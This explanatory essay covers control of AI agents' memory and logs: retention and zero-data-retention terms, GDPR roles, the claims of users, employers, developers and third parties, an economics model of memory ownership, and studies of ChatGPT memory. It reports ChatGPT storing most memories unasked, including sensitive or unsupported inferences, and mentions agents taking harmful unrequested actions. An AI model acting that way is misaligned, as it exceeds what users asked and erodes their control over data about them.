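# Who should control an AI agent's memory and logs when the user owns the deployment

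## What an agent records, and who the parties are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which answers messages, an agent can go through an inbox, find an unpaid bill and pay it. As it works, it records notes about people and tasks for later use, the text people typed and the responses, and the actions it took. When a person or a firm runs an agent for their own purposes, copies of these records end up in several places, and the person, the firm and the company that made the model can each claim them.

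An agent has two main parts. One is a language model, which takes in text (the prompt) and produces text. The other is the harness, the software around the model that runs its tools, stores its memory and logs its actions. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, calls it stateless, meaning that each request starts with only what the harness puts into the prompt. So every lasting record comes from the harness or from the servers that the prompts pass through.

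For example, a bookkeeper might run an agent on her own computer. The harness, a program on her machine, connects over the internet to a hosted model, meaning one that runs on a company's servers. The agent keeps a memory file about her clients, reads her email and pays invoices. One morning she types an instruction to pay the invoice that her print shop has just emailed.

### One task, step by step

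Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that runs inside Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The bookkeeper's agent works in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the memory file and her new request.
2. It sends the prompt to the servers where the model runs. A copy of her client notes has now left her computer, though she asked only about a printer.
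3. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, here a search of her inbox. The harness runs the search, appends the email to the prompt, and sends the whole of it to the model again.
4. The model outputs a request to pay. The harness checks that its permissions allow this, passes the order to the bank, and writes the time, the amount and the result to a log on her disk. The bank makes a record of its own.
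5. Once the model returns a message with no further tool call, the harness shows her the message and saves the exchange.
6. The agent adds a line to the memory file, for instance that the printer has a new account number. The harness will load that line into later prompts.

In step 3, Codex resends the earlier messages and tool calls with every new message, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. OpenAI's servers could store the history instead, but Codex does not use that option, partly so that it works for customers who want OpenAI to store nothing. Each request therefore sends the model everything the agent has read in the conversation, until the history grows too long for the model to process at once and the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

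Step 6 can happen without anyone asking for it. OpenClaw is a harness that people install on their own machines. Its *Memory overview* describes its memory as plain text files, some of which the harness loads at the start of each session. Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save important context, in a turn the user does not see. A background process called "dreaming" later scores the accumulated notes and moves some of them into long-term memory. Both processes are on by default. The bookkeeper's memory file will therefore eventually contain sentences she never wrote, and probably some about things nobody told the agent, such as a guess, based on the dates of emails, that a certain bakery pays late.

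### The kinds of record

Memory is information an agent stores for use in later sessions, including its own inferences. Conversation history is the stored text of what people said to the agent and what it answered. An action log is a time-stamped record of what the agent did, such as tool calls, file changes and payments. A session transcript may list messages and tool calls in order, so one file can be both conversation history and action log. The distinction still matters when someone needs only one of them. For example, a client who disputes a payment made by a bookkeeper's agent needs to know when the agent paid and how much, but doesn't need to read everything the bookkeeper typed that day.

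An abuse-monitoring log is the copy of prompts and outputs that a developer (the company that trained the model) keeps to look for misuse. In the documentation for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, OpenAI distinguishes these logs from what it calls application state. OpenAI uses the logs to enforce its usage policies and keeps them for up to 30 days by default. They may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as the output of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). Application state is data that some features have to store to work, and how long it lasts depends on the feature. The Responses interface, which Codex uses, stores responses for at least 30 days by default, while OpenAI's interfaces for conversations and for agents store state until the customer deletes it. OpenAI can therefore hold the same sentence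 about a client in two stores, one used to run the customer's features and the other to check for misuse.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on what it calls persistent state, proposes a wider unit than any of these. It calls an agent "always-on" if its actions depend partly on things it stored earlier, as well as on the current prompt. The bookkeeper's agent therefore qualifies if it has a memory file, even if it doesn't run around the clock. The survey divides the surrounding state into three layers. Object state is what the agent carries forward, such as facts, preferences, learned procedures and open tasks. The governance envelope records where each of those items came from and what it may be used for. External commitments are outside effects that the agent cannot simply take back, such as payments and sent messages.

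They write a single item of state as

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

where v is the content, a the authority that lets it influence an action, c its scope (which users, tools and times it applies to), m whether and how it may change, p its provenance, r a link to the decisions it influenced, k its type (evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment) and τ a timestamp. Most memory systems, they find, represent only v explicitly. For the bookkeeper that means a line reading "the bakery pays late" with nothing to show whether it came from her, from an email or from the model's own guess. If she deletes the line, any payment reminder the agent sent because of it stays sent.

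Ding and colleagues also counted how many of the 435 works deal with each operation, and one work could count under several. They found 269 on retrieving state, 200 on writing it, 88 on auditing, 66 on forgetting, and only 27 on rolling back a decision caused by bad state. They present these as estimates for the works they collected, not a census of the field. But they had deliberately searched for work on governance and deletion, which would raise the low numbers, so the imbalance is probably real, and software for accumulating records is much more developed than software for auditing them, deleting them or undoing their effects.

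### The parties

The user is the person who gives the agent its instructions. The deployer is the person or organisation that sets the agent up and is responsible for its use. The bookkeeper is both, but if she hires an assistant and lets him give the agent tasks, he becomes a user and she remains the deployer. In a company that provides agents to its staff, the employees are users and the employer is the deployer, and the two may want different things from the same log. A developer can also be a deployer. For example, the company behind a consumer chat app trains the model, runs the harness and sets the rules for both.

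Parties outside these roles may also hold records. The maker of the harness may be separate from the developer. OpenClaw, for example, belongs to an independent foundation. By default, the foundation receives a daily update check with the software version and machine type, but it receives no prompts or messages. A cloud provider may run the servers. Tools often belong to third parties, and OpenAI warns that data sent to an outside tool server falls under that server's own retention policy. New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief written before agents were widely used, describes an agent that books a doctor's appointment using a calendar, a navigation app and a health-care app, and asks who is responsible for securing memory that spans all of them. The people and businesses described in the records are also parties. The bakery and the printer appear in the bookkeeper's files,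 but neither had a say in how she set up her agent.

### Zero data retention

Some business customers can arrange zero data retention (ZDR), under which the developer does not keep prompts or outputs after answering a request. The text still reaches the developer's servers, because the model has to process it. *API and data retention*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, lists several limits. Customers must request ZDR, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation. ZDR does not cover features that depend on storage, such as uploaded files, or data that goes to third-party tools. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep what the law requires, and it may keep what its automated safety systems flag for up to two years. It always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI also requires prior approval for ZDR, and it always retains images that a classifier marks as possible child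 sexual abuse material. For some models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic requires 30 days of retention and offers ZDR only with express authorisation.

### Five degrees of owning a deployment

"The user owns the deployment" can describe very different arrangements. They differ mostly in custody, which means having the records on storage one controls. Custody is separate from holding the encryption keys and from being able to read the records.

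| Arrangement | With the user or deployer | With the developer | With others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer app | Access through the app | Memory, conversation history, action log, flagged content | Connected services, such as email |
| Business account | Access through the app; administrators set retention | The same records, under the organisation's settings | Connected services |
| Hosted model through the customer's own cloud | Memory, conversation history and action log, in rented storage | Prompts and outputs, if the developer handles the data | The cloud provider |
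| Harness on one's own computer, hosted model | Memory, conversation history, action log | Prompts and outputs, including any memory in them | Bank, email and chat services |
| Downloadable model on one's own hardware | All of the agent's own records | Nothing | Bank, email and chat services |

In a consumer app, the company stores the records and the user views them through the app. OpenAI saves ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them. If a conversation drew on a connected app, the data from that app stays with the conversation even after the user disconnects the app. OpenAI stores memories separately and notes that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if a user allows training on their chats, a de-identified copy may remain in the company's training pipelines for up to five years.

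With a business account, the records stay on the developer's servers, but the organisation has some control over them. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that saved files in Enterprise workspaces follow the workspace's retention policy. Anthropic keeps chats and files for the period the organisation sets, unless a user deletes them sooner. Organisations can retrieve such data through Anthropic's Compliance API. For this purpose, Anthropic also stores transcripts of sessions that ran on employees' own machines, for six years by default. An employee who sees the agent working on a laptop could easily assume that the transcript exists only there.

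Large firms often reach a hosted model through a cloud service they already rent, such as Amazon's or Google's. Their harness and memory can then sit in their own cloud account, but who handles the prompts depends on the specific service, even among those under Amazon's brand. Anthropic says the cloud provider is the data processor, the party that handles data on the customer's behalf, on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic itself is the processor on Claude Platform on AWS. Even where a model requires retention, Anthropic says Bedrock customers' retained data stays in AWS. Anthropic's *Data usage* notes that these customers can also manage their own encryption keys.

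The bookkeeper runs a harness on her laptop and uses a hosted model. According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, sessions, memory files and settings stay on the machine that runs the harness, while messages to the model go to the model provider. If she moves the harness to a rented server, the session files are stored on that server instead of her laptop. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, also stores transcripts on the user's disk, as unencrypted text for 30 days by default, and sends all prompts and outputs over the network.

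How long the developer then keeps the data depends on the account used with the harness, even when the program and the disk are identical. Anthropic deletes ordinary API customers' data within 30 days, with exceptions for flagged content and legal duties, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* If someone runs Claude Code on a consumer plan and allows training, Anthropic retains the data for five years. Users also can't always read the files on their own disks. Bolin explains that Codex can carry the model's earlier reasoning forward in encrypted form even for ZDR customers. OpenAI stores the decryption key and none of the data, so the customer holds data that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

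If the bookkeeper ran a downloadable model on her own hardware, she would send no prompts to a developer, but some of her data could still leave by other routes. By default, OpenClaw searches memory using an OpenAI service that turns text into numbers so that software can match it by meaning. She would have to choose a local substitute to keep that step on her machine. If she gives her instructions over WhatsApp or Telegram, the messages pass through those companies' servers, according to OpenClaw. Her bank would also have a record of the payments, wherever the model runs.

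## Ownership, control and the competing claims to the records

The line "the bakery pays late" in the bookkeeper's memory file is stored on her laptop and, for a while, on the developer's servers. The law rarely has a useful answer to who owns that line. Most legal systems treat a laptop as property but not the information on it. Someone who copies the file doesn't deprive her of it, as someone who took the laptop would. She minds the copying because of what that person can now learn or do.

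Contracts, data protection law, trade secret law and custody settle most disputes over records. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer keeps all rights to its inputs and owns the outputs, and Anthropic transfers to the customer whatever rights it has in them, "if any". OpenAI's *Services Agreement* has nearly the same clause. There may be no rights to transfer. Copyright is the most likely way to own a piece of text, and according to Terms.Law, a legal information site, the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not establish authorship of an AI's output. The clauses also apply only between the customer and the developer, so they give the customer no rights against a third party who obtains the records.

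Owning the outputs also does not stop the developer from keeping them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to designate certain models as "Covered Models" and then retain and review customers' inputs and outputs, even if it had promised the customer zero data retention. A customer may therefore be unable to delete every copy of a text they own.

Data protection law gives people rights over information about themselves, no matter who wrote or holds it. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The bookkeeper's client list might qualify. Sending it to a developer doesn't necessarily end the protection if the developer has promised confidentiality, and Anthropic treats customer content as the customer's confidential information. But someone who works out the same facts independently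 is free to use them.

In practice, custody often matters more than the competing claims to the records, because whoever holds the files can copy, edit or delete them immediately, while everyone else has to ask the holder or sue.

### The powers inside "ownership"

It is more useful to split ownership into separate powers and ask who has each. The table does this for the bookkeeper.

| Power | What it allows | Who has it in the bookkeeper's case |
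| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | Keeping the record on storage one controls | She holds the memory file and action log; the developer holds recent prompts; the bank holds its payment records |
| Read | Seeing the content in a form one can understand | She can read her plain-text files; the developer can read the prompts, within its terms |
| Correct | Changing a record that is wrong | She can edit her file; only the bank can correct the bank's record |
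| Move | Taking the record to another service and using it there | She can copy the file, though another harness may not make good use of it |
| Delete | Destroying a copy | She can delete hers; the developer deletes its own on its own schedule |
| Scan | Running software over the record to look for something | The developer checks prompts for misuse; she can run any program she likes on her files |
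| Disclose | Showing the record to someone else | She can show a client the log; the developer and the bank can each have to answer a court |
| Exclude others | Stopping other people from doing any of these things | She can lock her laptop, but nobody can shut out everyone else |

A party can have several of these without the others. Codex users, for example, hold the model's encrypted reasoning but cannot read it. A developer can scan a prompt with a classifier without any employee reading it. If the developer suspends the bookkeeper's account, she loses the model but keeps her memory file.

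A customer's power to have its data deleted depends on the exceptions in its contract with the provider. When a contract ends, Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* requires the company to delete the customer's data within 30 days, except where the law requires storage, where the two sides are in dispute, or where Anthropic needs the data "to combat harmful use of the Services". The equivalent clause in OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) makes an exception only for data that the law requires OpenAI to keep.

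People who say they own something usually mean they can exclude others from it. Nobody has that power over the line about the bakery. The bookkeeper can't make the developer delete it immediately, the developer can't remove it from her laptop, and the baker, whom it describes, doesn't know it exists.

### Controllers and processors

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties by role instead of by ownership. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and answers for it to regulators and to the people the data describes. A processor handles the data for the controller, following its instructions. Organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers. According to a summary by Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, adopted guidance in June 2025 that bases these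 roles on who actually makes the decisions, regardless of the labels in the contract.

The developers nonetheless try to settle the matter by contract. With business customers, Anthropic names the customer as controller and itself as processor, and OpenAI also takes the role of processor. This leaves most of the work to the bookkeeper. Under OpenAI's addendum, she must have any legally required consents before sending personal data, and she is responsible for choosing lawful retention settings. If she is only a processor for her clients, as a bookkeeper can be, OpenAI becomes a sub-processor, one step further from the people in the records.

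Suppose the baker suspects that an AI company has information about him. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so he has rights if the line is about him personally, as it would be if he trades under his own name. Under its addendum, OpenAI will not answer his request without the bookkeeper's written authorisation, though it may redirect him to her. Anthropic would forward his request to her and may tell him to contact her directly. This arrangement is reasonable if he knows that she uses an agent, but otherwise he has no particular reason to write to anyone.

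The roles are different for consumers. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists personal use of the Claude app among the cases where the company may act as controller, and says the commercial customer is the controller of personal data in prompts that come through a business product. A person who uses an agent only for private household matters usually has no duties under the GDPR.

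A developer that keeps prompts to look for misuse may be a controller rather than a processor. A processor follows the customer's instructions, and both companies count the agreement as one of those instructions. A customer who accepts the terms for Covered Models has therefore formally instructed Anthropic to retain and review her prompts. If she uses the model through a cloud platform, then under the terms Anthropic also processes this data on her behalf. But Anthropic chooses which models to cover, and she can't use them without agreeing. By the standard in the CNIL's guidance, this looks like a controller's decision, at least for the safety review, and a regulator could reasonably treat it as one.

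*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*, a July 2026 note by the CNIL and France's Council for AI and Digital Technology (CIANum), keeps the principle that there must always be an identifiable controller, but finds that agents can make it hard to work out who that is and who is only a processor. One reason is that a main agent often hands parts of a task to specialised agents, each with its own memory, and they may call on outside services that the user never mentioned. A person who wants a mistake corrected may then be unable to find out which agent collected the information, where it is now, whether the agent passed it on, or which controller to ask.

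For example, the bookkeeper might ask her agent to chase late payers, and the agent might send the baker's name to a credit-checking service she has never heard of. She chose the purpose, but the agent chose the service, which will decide for itself what to do with the name. She is probably still the controller for her agent's part. The agent can't be the controller because, as CIANum and CNIL point out, an AI system has no legal personality and can't be held liable. The credit service is probably a controller for what it does next. The Spanish regulator reached a similar view in February 2026. Iglesias reports in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the regulator wants specific analysis of the roles when an agent uses third-party services, and expects the controller to document where data flows.

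CIANum and CNIL propose better tracing as one remedy. For every task, the user should be able to see which personal data the system used, which agents and services took part, what they exchanged and in what order. That would help the bookkeeper answer the baker. It would also create another record with the baker's name, which is somewhat at odds with the note's advice to keep agents' memories small and let their contents expire. The note suggests that the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national regulators coordinate, write recommendations for those who develop and deploy agents, but it doesn't assign the roles itself.

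### What the user, the deployer and the developer can each claim

The legal roles determine who has which duties today. Whether that is the right allocation depends on the arguments behind each party's claim.

The user's argument goes roughly like this:

1. The memory describes me, including my habits and how I make decisions.
2. I helped to make it, through what I typed and what I corrected.
3. People should control what describes them and what they helped to make, especially if someone else could use it to influence them.
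4. So I should control the memory.

*The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025), a position paper, defends the third premise at length. Brcic argues that the more an assistant remembers about someone, the more useful it is and the harder it becomes to leave, and that whoever holds the memory could alter it to shift what the person prefers or believes. He wants people to be able to change or delete an assistant's memory of them at will and to take it to another provider. Brcic also conjectures that the value of memory grows more than proportionally with its depth, but leaves measuring this to future work.

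The first two premises are also true of other people. "The bakery pays late" describes the baker more than it describes the bookkeeper, and the model worked it out from the baker's emails. If people had sole control of a line because it describes them or because they helped produce it, several people would have sole control of the same line. The argument supports powers that many people can have at once, such as reading or copying a record, much better than it supports the power to exclude others.

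A deployer's claim to the records rests on payment and liability. She can argue that whoever must answer for an action needs the record of it, and so should control the record. The bookkeeper pays for the service, and under Anthropic's commercial terms she is responsible for all activity under her account and for deciding whether outputs need human review. She must also defend Anthropic against outside claims that arise from her inputs or from use that breaks its policies, while Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that their use of the service infringes intellectual property. Apart from these duties to defend each other, neither side owes the other more than the fees of the past 12 months, so if the agent pays €20,000 into the wrong account, she can recover little of it from Anthropic.

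Paying for the deployment adds little to the user's claim to control the records, since payment buys only what the contract grants. Liability is a better reason, but it supports access to the evidence rather than control, which would include the power to destroy it. If the printer never received the money, the printer needs the action log too, and the bookkeeper has a motive to lose it. Her liability justifies giving her a full copy, but it is also a reason not to let her hold the only reliable one.

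A developer might claim the records because its model produced the text, much as makers of tractors and cars have claimed the data their machines generate. But AI developers have largely given up this argument in their own contracts. Anthropic disclaims any rights it receives in business customers' content and agrees not to train models on it unless the customer opts in through Anthropic's development partner program.

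The remaining argument for developer access is that it can help prevent harm. An agent can do serious damage to people outside the contract, either through misuse, where a person intends the harm, or through misbehaviour, where the agent takes harmful action that nobody asked for. The developer is often the only party that can compare records across many customers, and the only one that can change the model, so it should be able to keep and scan some of those records. The best objection is that preventing harm could justify scanning prompts and keeping some of them for a limited time, but not using them for anything else. Even keeping them is justified only if the logs catch harms that less intrusive checks would miss, which is a factual question about how misuse works.

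### People in the records who never agreed

The baker, the printer and everyone else who emails the bookkeeper have a claim because the records can affect them, regardless of payment, authorship or a contract. An agent that has noted that the baker "pays late" may refuse him credit or send him an unpleasant reminder. These people never agreed to any of this, and the bookkeeper's agreement with the developer can't count as their consent. On this view, they should at least be able to learn what the records contain about them and have errors corrected.

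The main objection to giving everyone mentioned in the records full control over them is that this would make the records useless and harm other people mentioned in them. A printer who had been paid twice could delete the proof. A baker who could read the user's whole conversation history to check what it said about him would also see the finances of her other clients. Even a narrower search for every line about him could require the agent to index people more thoroughly than it did before.

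These are good reasons to refuse the baker a veto, but he still has a claim to have the guess about late payment corrected. The GDPR takes roughly this middle position. It gives people rights to access, correct and erase data about themselves, with exceptions, and leaves the controller to carry them out. The baker can only use these rights if he knows there is a controller.

### Employees and employers

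When the user and the deployer are different people, the two claims conflict. Suppose the bookkeeper hires an assistant who works with the agent for a year. By then the agent's memory includes which clients want paper invoices, but also how the assistant words difficult emails, that he is slow on Mondays, and that he once asked the agent to move a meeting because of a hospital appointment.

The contracts favour the employer. Anthropic's terms for its Team and Enterprise plans require an organisation to tell its users that it can access and control the data they submit, and to get any legally required consent from them. In a support article on its role as processor, Anthropic describes the organisation as keeping control over its users' data. A newer privacy policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, gives an employer-provided account as an example of when the commercial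 customer is the controller.

The employer can argue, as deployers usually do, that it is liable for what the assistant and the agent do. That argument is convincing for the invoices, but it's hard to see how it extends to his Mondays or the hospital. Giving employees notice doesn't fix this, because an employee who needs the job can't easily refuse. Employees should probably at least be able to read and correct what the memory contains about them personally, while the employer keeps control of what concerns the work.

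A memory file mixes information about the employer's business with information about the employee, sometimes in one sentence. CIANum and CNIL suggest separate memories for separate purposes, to limit how much an agent stores. This would also make it easier to divide the records when an employee leaves. It would still be unclear who should get the notes on how the employee writes, which the employer might want to keep using.

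### "Beyond Provenance": a model of jointly produced memory

All of these claims concern a memory that already exists. *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026), an economics paper, instead examines how the allocation of rights affects whether anyone keeps the memory accurate. Copying a memory costs almost nothing, and many services can use it at once. But preferences change, so someone has to keep the memory up to date, and the paper assumes that this takes effort from both the person described and the company that runs the system.

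The model has a person, a platform and a range of buyers who would pay to use the person's memory. One can imagine a business that wants an agent to handle its accounts the way this bookkeeper would. The quality of the memory changes over time as

Qₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Qₜ + Y

where δ is the share that goes stale in each period and Y is the new quality that the two sides add. In the simplest version, Y = η_S·e + η_P·x, where e is the person's effort (corrections, feedback), x is the platform's engineering effort, and the two η's measure how productive each kind of effort is. The cost of effort rises with its square.

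The fraction of buyers who get access is n, which they call reach. Each use also exposes the person, because a memory good enough to imitate her is good enough to exploit her. They write this harm as λ per use and per unit of quality, on a scale where the keenest buyer values the memory at 1. The gain to each side from one more unit of quality is then

w_S = u_S + αR(n) + (τ − λ)n  for the person

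w_P = u_P + (1 − α)R(n) − τn  for the platform

Here u_S and u_P are each side's private benefits, R(n) = n(1 − n) is the licence revenue, α is the person's share of it, and τ is the amount the platform pays the person for each use.

**The rights-separation theorem.** The first part of the theorem is that no division of the proceeds gets the right effort from both sides. Suppose an extra hour of corrections by the bookkeeper would add €10 to the memory's total value. If she gets only €5 of this, she won't do the work when the hour costs her €7, although it would be worthwhile overall. To choose correctly, she has to gain the full €10, and the platform likewise has to gain the full value of its own improvements. They can't both get all the value, because each euro can go to only one of them and buyers keep some of it. Making one side the owner is just the most lopsided way to divide it. Chen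 and colleagues apply this known result about teams to a case where the asset describes one of the team members.

Second, if quality is fixed and there is no payment per use, a platform that decides how widely to sell a person's memory will sell it to half the buyers, whatever share of the revenue she gets and however much harm she suffers. Raising her share therefore doesn't change how widely her memory spreads, but letting her make the decision does.

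They then compare the two simplest regimes, leaving out private benefits. If the platform owns everything, the person bears the exposure, earns nothing and makes no effort. If the person owns everything, the platform makes no effort. Ownership by the person is better for society if

k_S(1 − λ)⁴ > k_P(1 − 2λ)

where k_S and k_P measure how much quality each side's effort produces for its cost. With λ = 0.2, the person's effort would have to be about 1.5 times as productive as the platform's. Once λ reaches 0.5, ownership by the person always wins. When the two sides are about equally productive, though, both regimes do worse than one in which each side has a continuing stake. If they are exactly equal, the model's best workable arrangement under the person's control lets her decide who may use the memory and gives her about 29% of the licence revenue, plus a payment for each use. So in this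 case she has most of the control and a minority of the revenue share.

The paper's most surprising result is that policies that spread memory more widely, such as portability, can reduce the stock of good memory in the long run. Wider use exposes the person more. If she isn't paid for that exposure, she benefits less from each correction and makes fewer of them. In the version of the model with no payments to her, new quality falls as reach grows whenever k_S·λ > k_P(1 − 2n), where n is the share of buyers with access. If both sides are equally productive and λ is 0.3, this happens once n exceeds 35%, assuming she still benefits enough from the memory herself to make any effort.

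This is a weaker argument against portability than it may seem, because portability matters in the theorem only by increasing the number of buyers who use the memory. If the bookkeeper moves her file from one agent to another for her own use and stops using the first, the number of uses needn't rise, and the result doesn't apply. Chen and colleagues themselves favour requiring portability, because a platform in their model gains nothing from offering it and because calling someone the owner achieves little if she can't move the memory. They recommend combining it with payment to the person.

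They also find that telling people their memory is being extracted isn't enough without payment. People who know this but aren't paid have a reason to behave misleadingly, for instance by hiding how they really set prices, so the platform does better by keeping them unaware. They also show that selling memory can harm people outside the deal, because similar people make similar decisions and a detailed memory of one bookkeeper reveals something about others who never sold theirs.

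To test the results, they simulated an economy whose true parameters they knew. Across 36 settings, the theorem correctly predicted whether wider reach would raise or lower the stock of memory at about 86% of the points where it predicted a noticeable effect. In the worst group this was 51%, no better than chance. An earlier version of the test had given 98.9%, which they trace to a flawed way of selecting the points. The simulation also weakened their recommendation to limit reach. Under the formulas, the best reach was about two thirds of what it would be if effort didn't matter, but in the simulation it averaged 83%. There was little reason for any limit once the person's effort had stopped contributing.

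No real users took part, so the results depend on the model's assumptions. It assumes that everyone can verify where a memory came from, that the person and the platform know all its uses, that nobody can write a contract for each bit of effort, that both sides can commit to the terms in advance, and that money can make up for exposure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is doubtful, since being known accurately by a company one didn't choose may be an injury that no royalty offsets. The model also has only one platform, whereas the bookkeeper's records involve a harness maker and a developer with separate interests. Each memory in the model describes one person, which leaves out the baker. Chen and colleagues call this the exclusion they are "least comfortable with", because most real histories describe several people.

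The most important assumption in the argument about portability is that the person's effort makes a real difference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if it doesn't, the argument fails and ownership by the platform becomes the efficient arrangement. This may be the case for agents. The bookkeeper's agent learns mostly by reading email that she would write anyway, and its harness sorts its notes in the background without asking her. She might still improve the agent a lot by correcting its mistakes, or make it much worse by cutting off its access to her inbox. To help find out how much users' effort matters, Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which a platform randomly varies how often it asks users for corrections and how much engineering it puts into the memory, then measures how well the agent performs.

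## Reading and correcting the records

An owner who can't read an agent's records can't check its work. Suppose a fraudster emails a new account number for a printing firm, and a bookkeeper's agent pays him €4,000. She needs the records to find out why the agent trusted the email and whether it will pay him again next month. She also has to read them before she can decide which to correct, delete or show to her bank.

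### Four levels of access

Access to an agent's records can mean several things, and they would help her to different degrees.

| What the owner can see | What she would learn about the fraud | What she still wouldn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A summary of memory | The agent keeps payment details for her suppliers | That the printer's details changed |
| The stored entries | The new account number is in memory | Whether the agent relied on it |
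| What the harness retrieved for a given answer | The prompt before the payment contained the email or the memory entry | What the agent then did |
| The actions taken | The time, the amount and the receiving account | Why the agent paid |

People can easily confuse what an agent has stored with what it used to make a decision. Memory changes constantly, so the file she opens on Friday may differ from the one the harness loaded on Monday, when the agent made the payment. To reconstruct what the agent used on Monday, she needs a copy of the prompt, or at least a dated copy of the file. Ding and colleagues found that most memory systems don't record which decisions an entry influenced.

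ChatGPT users can review, change and delete their saved memories, and the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, used such copies. The files contained the conversations, the time of each message, the model used, and the messages to "bio", the internal tool that writes ChatGPT's memory entries. The researchers could use the messages to "bio" to trace each memory back to the user message that triggered it. A determined user could do the same, but could not learn which later answers drew on the memory. When Anthropic added memory to Claude in 2025, it took a simpler approach and showed users a single summary that they could edit.

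A business account's administrator can often see the agent's actions too, because the session transcripts available through Anthropic's Compliance API may list tool calls. These transcripts would help an employer trace a wrong payment, but they would also reveal everything else the employee typed in that session.

Someone who runs their own harness can see the most. The bookkeeper can open her plain-text memory file in any editor and keep dated copies with version-control software. Her harness assembles each prompt on her machine, where software can save it in full. She still can't see the developer's abuse-monitoring log, and some of the text on her disk may be encrypted.

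### Memory that nobody requested

A user who tells an agent to remember that she sends invoices on the first of the month knows that the entry exists. If the system saves something automatically, she may not know there is anything to check.

Dash and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT updates its memory without being asked. They recruited users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The study covers 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States, who requested their ChatGPT data and donated it. Of these, 65 had memory entries, 2,050 in total. The researchers searched the message that triggered each entry for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". They found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%, and ChatGPT had started the other 96% unasked.

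A keyword search misses requests that are phrased differently, and it could count a message about saving money as a request. But even if the true number of requests were three times the number found, ChatGPT would still have started about 88% of the entries.

About 7% of the entries ChatGPT stored contained data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health, beliefs and sexual orientation, and 35 of the 65 people had at least one such entry, although OpenAI's documentation describes ChatGPT as trained not to remember sensitive information proactively unless the user asks. These figures are rough, because Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the entries, and on a sample of 100 its labels matched those of human annotators only 73% of the time. They also report that 28% of entries contained personal data. That is surely too low under the GDPR's definition, which covers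 any information relating to an identifiable person and would include almost everything ChatGPT remembers about an account holder.

GPT-4o was more reliable in recognising entries about a person's mental life, with 93% agreement. These entries made up 52% of the total. Most recorded something the user wanted or intended, but one example describes a fear of failure, particularly over career decisions.

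The paper's main accuracy figure is that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, but it measures the average share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history. "The bakery pays late" would score well even if those words came from four unrelated messages. The history also included earlier memories, which ChatGPT had written itself.

In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 ratings and agreed with about 94% of them. People with any memories had 32 on average, of which about three would be weakly supported or unsupported. Some of these were probably correct, because the judge couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Others were guesses, such as when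 one user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless and probably true, but a similar guess that someone has a disease because they asked about its symptoms could be wrong, since they may be asking for a relative.

An early mistake may also lead to later ones. When Dash and colleagues added memories from past conversations to the comparison, the word overlap rose from 70% to 84%. They suggest that old memories may influence new ones. The rise is weak evidence, since a longer text will contain more matching words anyway. But a memory in the prompt can affect whatever the model writes next, including new memories, so errors are worth correcting early.

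They also built a tool that rewrites a message before anything is stored, so that the message no longer describes the sender. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged nearly all the rewritten versions more private, and ChatGPT's answers stayed fairly similar. The tool could protect people who never open a settings page. It would be less useful to the bookkeeper, whose agent has to identify whose invoice it is paying.

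### A proposal for memory that users can inspect and edit

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose that regulators require agents to give users access to the agent's memory. They examined 22 agent systems and identified six interface features that a law could require. One is memory that users can inspect, change, delete and add to, including what the agent inferred about them. They want these controls to be easy to find, and suggest a rule on how many clicks it takes to reach them.

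Laws already require marketing emails to include a one-click way to unsubscribe, which forces senders to build systems that stop the emails. Feng and colleagues expect rules about agents' interfaces to force similar changes in the underlying systems, and they want outside evaluators to test whether the controls work. For instance, a tester could delete a memory and then check whether the agent still acts on it.

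Feng and colleagues based their proposal on an analysis of designs and did not test whether people would use the controls or spot errors with them. They call for tests of how such rules affect users. They acknowledge that developers already have a reason to offer editable memory, since it makes a product easier to use, and they want regulators to start with features that developers have no such incentive to offer. They still want a rule on memory so that developers can't later remove the feature for convenience or under market pressure.

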